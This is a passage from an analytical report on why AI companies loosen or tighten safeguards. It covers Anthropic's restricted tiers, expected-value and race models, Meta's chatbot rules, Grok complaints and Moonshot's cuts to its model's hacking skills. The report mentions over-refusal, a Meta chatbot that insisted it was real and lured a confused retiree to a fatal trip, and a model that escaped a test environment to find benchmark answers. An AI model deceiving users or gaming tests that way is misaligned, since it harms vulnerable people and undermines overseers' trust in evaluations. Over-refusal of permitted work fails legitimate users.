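By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the division between Fable and Mythos had become a permanent feature of its products. The two are again versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone. Both versions cost the same, a fifth less than Fable 5 did in June.

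The biggest change is who can get the restricted version. In April Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of partners. Now security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program and biologists through its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The security programme also offers advanced functions on some of the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic still decides who qualifies and keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default.

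Foreign organisations had less access than American ones. Glasswing had been expanding into more than 15 countries when the June order arrived, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. Presumably, a foreign water company could have kept using the older Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover, but could not have used the better model that American companies were getting. Anthropic's November page no longer mentions a restriction to the United States.

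For most work, Fable, the public model, performs nearly as well as Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards. The larger differences are in attacking computer systems and designing proteins, where Anthropic published scores only for Mythos. OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a cybersecurity test in the same table, compared with 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. The two companies' scores come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show which model would be more dangerous if misused.

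## Why a company might launch permissively

Anthropic launched Fable with strict filters, which annoyed some customers, and relaxed them later. Other companies have launched with looser filters and tightened them afterward. A simple calculation, using invented numbers for illustration, shows when that can benefit a company, though there is no evidence that any company has used it.

### The launch as a bet

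Suppose a permissive launch gains a company G in users, revenue or attention. With probability p, an incident follows and forces a rollback. The incident costs the company C, and only a fraction r of the gain survives the rollback. On average, the launch pays when

G − p[C + (1 − r)G] > 0

If G = 10, p = 0.5 and r = 0.8, a rollback loses the company 2 of its 10, so an incident costs C + 2 in total. With an even chance of an incident, the expected loss is half that total. The launch is worthwhile on average if this is less than 10, which means C must be below 18. The company could therefore face an even chance of an incident costing nearly twice its potential gain and still expect a net gain.

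Launching permissively is more attractive when a rival is permissive. If a strict launch would lose the company 3 to that rival, a permissive launch only has to do better than −3, so the limit on C rises to 24.

| Change to the starting numbers | The launch pays while C is below |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| A strict launch would lose 3 to a rival | 24 |
| An incident is unlikely (p = 0.2) | 48 |
| An incident is very likely (p = 0.8) | 10.5 |
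| The whole gain disappears after a rollback (r = 0) | 10 |
| Existing users leave as well (r = −0.5) | 5 |

The limit depends heavily on p, the chance of an incident, which managers have to guess before launch. If they guess 20% when it is really 80%, they will accept more than four times as much damage as they should.

Fines raise C only in proportion to the chance that the company has to pay them. If regulators fine one company in ten after an incident, a fine of 100 adds 10 to C. The law may also cap the amount. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer law 75,000 times in its treatment of children and ordered it to pay $375 million ($5,000 per violation), which Fortune (2026) reports was the maximum.

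In August the judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards, including restrictions on AI chatbots (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Such orders can also lower r by taking away part of what the company gained. The penalties cover Meta's social media platforms as a whole, so they don't show how much its chatbots cost it. Meta plans to appeal.

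Liability determines how much of the harm the company pays for. Suppose an incident causes 40 in harm and the company is liable for 10. With the starting numbers, the permissive launch is worth 4 to the company on average, while other people lose an average of 15. If the company were liable for all 40, the launch would be worth −11 to it on average, and a company that cared only about profit would not go ahead.

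A lasting loss of trust lowers r and can spread to other products. When Meta introduced an always-on AI agent in August 2026, Fortune (2026) called it a hard sell for a company already struggling to convince the public to trust it with much less sensitive data. But distrust only costs a company money if customers act on it, and a woman shown in a sexualised picture may never have been a customer.

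The other terms can also vary a lot between products. Most of Sora's first million downloads probably came before its main restrictions, which suggests a high r at first, although many of those users soon left. OpenAI's investors thought adult mode had a small upside, or a low G. The formula also leaves out the incidents that a strict launch can cause, such as the one over Gemini's pictures of Vikings.

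### What rivals do to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. If it works, it is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a loser as a disaster.

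A team that cuts its precautions is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams (n) and more enmity (e) reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

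Setting μ = 1 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

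Content rules fit this model in some ways. A company can make its product more attractive by being less cautious, and it can see what its rivals allow as soon as they launch. OpenAI's head of media partnerships gave competition as a reason for Sora's loose rules.

But competition over content rules has no single winner, since people can use several image generators at once. In the model, a disaster wipes out the winner's prize, so even a reckless team has something to lose. When most of the harm falls on outsiders, a company may keep its prize, which gives it less reason to be careful than the model implies. On the other hand, the model ends when the first AI is built, whereas a company that launches an image tool can tighten its rules the following week.

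The finding concerns information about how capable each team is. It isn't an argument against publishing safety tests, which might reassure rivals that they don't need to cut corners.

### When companies would all prefer stricter rules

Being first to market is valuable in many industries, including medicine, but that incentive hasn't destroyed product safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) plausibly attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which hold companies in established industries responsible for more of the harm they cause. They argue that these pressures are weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm affects third parties.

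Askell and colleagues argue that AI companies may face a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that all of them were careful but has a reason to be careless itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies earn 5 each if both launch strictly and 2 each if both launch permissively. If only one is permissive, it earns 7 and the strict one earns nothing. Each company earns more by being permissive whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 5.

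A company may attract more public anger when it is the only permissive one. If that lowers its payoff from 7 to 4, a company that is sure its rival will be strict now earns more by being strict too. A company that isn't sure should still be strict if it thinks the chance of a strict rival is above two in three. The best choice therefore depends on trust between the companies and on all four possible payoffs. Penalties for carelessness make cooperation easier, and so does reducing what a careful company loses when its rival is careless. The competitor clauses in safety frameworks are a form of conditional cooperation, because they let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does not match them.

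The paper assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though it accepts that latecomers sometimes do better. It mostly treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which its authors don't believe but consider a useful worst case. They also point out that a company can fail to cooperate unintentionally, because it didn't foresee the consequences of neglecting safety.

The argument has a more serious limit when applied to content rules, because cooperation can solve the problem only if the companies would be better off with stricter rules. If permissive image tools bring every company more users while strangers bear the harm, the companies have no shared problem to solve. Pollution can work the same way, and the New Mexico judge compared Meta's platforms to factories whose pollution was the psychological harm to children. In such cases the law has to change what companies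 pay.

Competition over content rules can also be good for the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts the companies involved but helps their customers. Competition to refuse fewer harmless requests would be similar.

### What Meta's managers reportedly wanted

Some of the best evidence about motives comes from Meta, which offers AI companions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. At first it strictly limited racy conversation, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). Then, when contestants at the 2023 hacker conference Defcon tried to make several companies' chatbots misbehave, Meta's was much harder to manipulate than its rivals' but also more boring.

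People familiar with the episode told the *Journal* that product managers had relayed a complaint from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the team was being too cautious. Meta then loosened its rules to allow explicit content in romantic role-play. Staff warned that this would give minors access to sexual role-play and give adults access to characters that posed as minors. In autumn 2024 Zuckerberg reportedly asked why the chatbots needed such strict limits and said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this."

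The *Journal* held hundreds of test conversations starting in January 2025 and found that Meta's main assistant took part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta called the *Journal*'s use of the product "manufactured" and denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards.

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was genuine but called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also admitted that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently.

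The claim of error is hard to accept in full. The document recorded approval from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, according to the Reuters report carried by Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025). The rules also prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had evidently considered where to set the limit.

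*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) cites current and former employees who said the standards reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said Zuckerberg had scolded managers for their caution and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. This closely matches the *Journal*'s account, though the two news organisations may have shared some sources.

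Internal Meta messages became public in January 2026, when New Mexico filed them in its case against the company. Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), another Reuters story, quotes a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. In March 2024, one employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls, but the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

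Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages in the filing. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) includes a warning from a reader with long experience of a large company that a manager's claim about what the chief executive said is not the same as the chief executive saying it. According to another message, Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. Stone cited this message in Meta's defence and accused the state of cherry-picking.

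There is good evidence that Meta deliberately loosened its rules to make its chatbots more engaging, and that its staff warned of the risk to minors. The evidence that Zuckerberg wanted minors to have sexual conversations is much weaker. He may have wanted fewer limits in general without thinking enough about who would use the chatbots.

Meta then restricted them in steps:

| Date | What came shortly before | What Meta changed | What it kept |
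|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Lobbying by staff and senior executives | Barred registered teenagers from user-made chatbots | Its main assistant for everyone aged 13 and over |
| By April 2025 | The *Journal* shared its findings | Blocked sexual role-play with teenagers in the main assistant | Romantic role-play for adults |
| August 2025 | Reuters asked about the rulebook | Deleted the passages on romance with children | Romance with adults, and permission to give false information |
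| October 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry | Announced new parental controls | A limited set of characters for teenagers |
| January 2026 | The New Mexico trial was days away | Paused teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide | The main assistant for teenagers |

The first restriction shows that internal pressure sometimes worked, but the later ones followed questions from outside the company. Meta gave a different reason for the January pause, saying in an update to *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that it was building a better version of the characters. The outside questions and the work on a new version may both have played a part.

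Meta had changed its product by April 2025 but kept its written permission for romance with children until August. Without the leaked rulebook, outsiders would not have known that Meta's standards still allowed what it had told the *Journal* it was preventing.

The rules Meta kept could also put people at risk. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old stroke survivor who had recently begun having bouts of confusion, died in March 2025 after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot. It had flirted with him, insisted that it was real and given him an address. Horwitz found no rule in the standards against chatbots claiming to be human or suggesting a meeting, and the same character was still doing both four months after his death.

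### Grok users who felt cheated

Complaints to the FTC about Grok provide evidence of demand for looser rules. Novak (2026), in *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, reports that the agency had 873 complaints mentioning the chatbot and released 153 of them to Gizmodo. Many were about difficulty cancelling or usage limits, and the phrase "bait and switch" came up often.

Some of the complaints were about moderation. A subscriber in Minnesota wrote in May 2026 that Grok had begun blocking nearly every video request, including ones that had worked in previous weeks with the same pictures and prompts. Someone in Texas wanted to make explicit deepfakes with no censorship. A writer in New Jersey complained that Grok refused to write a fictional kidnapping and lectured users about morality.

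The Texan wanted something close to what had caused January's scandal, while the writer had probably run into an over-refusal. A company that counted both as demand for looser rules would overestimate how much it had to allow to satisfy its users. Other complaints were about too little moderation, including an allegation that Grok had produced an unrequested picture of a child being harmed.

Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaints, and people who write to a regulator are not typical customers. But the complaints show that at least some people had paid for permissive tools and felt cheated when the rules changed. One complainant claimed that a bank had refunded the full amount because of "a mass cancellation". A company that attracts customers by promising few limits may lose them after a rollback, along with some of the money they have already paid. For such a company, r could be much lower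 than 0.8.

### Other reasons to loosen a rule

A wish for more users is only one possible motive, and a company can have several at once. Each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Winning users | Managers talk about usage or rivals when they loosen a rule, and resist safeguards that would reduce use |
| Correcting over-refusal | The company has evidence of needless refusals beforehand, and the new permissions cover harmless requests |
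| Belief in free expression | The company also allows speech that is unpopular or unprofitable, and defends it under pressure |
| Political pressure | Rules on political subjects change soon after a threat or a change of government, often at several companies |
| Learning through deployment | The company starts small, decides what to measure and acts on its own findings |
| Poor foresight | Nobody in the company predicted the harm, and it adds the missing test afterwards |

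Refusing too many requests may have been part of Meta's original problem, since its safety limits had made the chatbot dull. But Meta could have corrected that without making an exception for explicit role-play.

Belief in free expression has more support as an explanation. The February 2024 summary recorded Zuckerberg's view that Meta should frame its "narrative" around "choice and non-censorship". The word "narrative" suggests a concern with presentation, but people also present principles they sincerely hold. The rulebook also allowed content that was unlikely to attract many users, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta kept romantic role-play for adults after each round of criticism, which fits both a belief in adults' freedom and a wish to keep them as users. However, it deleted the passages on children without defending them.

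Political pressure explains little about why Meta loosened its rules for AI companions in 2023 and early 2024, when politicians were not asking for more romantic chatbots. Senator Edward Markey's office wrote to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023, and in 2025 Markey accused Meta of revising its rules only after Reuters exposed them. Political pressure is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's image rules of March 2025, but it is unproven.

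Altman defended Sora by arguing that companies learn from deployment, which is reasonable when a company could not have found the problem in advance. But Meta's staff had already found the problem with its assistant. One employee wrote that it would break its rules within a few prompts, even after the user claimed to be 13. If a company finds a problem in its own tests but acts only after a newspaper finds the same problem, it has learned from deployment mainly how much the public minds.

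At least one Meta executive foresaw trouble. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta wanted its AI companions to become known for sexual interactions with teenagers, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". But others may not have believed him, and Zuckerberg may simply have thought a backlash was unlikely.

It is hard to tell whether a company launched permissively out of ambition or poor foresight, because managers who badly want a product to succeed are likely to play down the chance of an incident. OpenAI's daily-user target could have had this effect without anyone deciding to accept more harm. The most informative documents are therefore those written when managers had to choose between a safeguard and more users.

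### A company that accepted a lower score

Companies sometimes limit their models despite competition. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to let anyone download by 4 November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available AI could do.

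Moonshot measured the effect on its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

If Moonshot had not reduced its model's hacking ability, it could have advertised the model as the better of the two open models at hacking. It chose to come second and described the reduction openly in a section of its launch post. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) considered that section unusually frank for a launch post.

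A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter after an incident, but Moonshot can't recall downloaded copies of its model or make users apply its filters. The damage from an incident could therefore keep growing, which helps explain why it made sense to act before release.

The precaution probably also did little to hurt sales, because it weakened an ability that few ordinary customers would miss and preserved the model's coding ability, one of its main selling points. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the model mainly for coding, 3D design and financial research. On a test of coding agents, it scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

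The company also had reasons to look responsible. In July the White House had accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Political pressure may have encouraged stricter limits in this case.

The cuts reduced the model's hacking ability modestly. It failed 19% of hacking tasks, up from 9.5%, but could still solve more than twice as many as K3.
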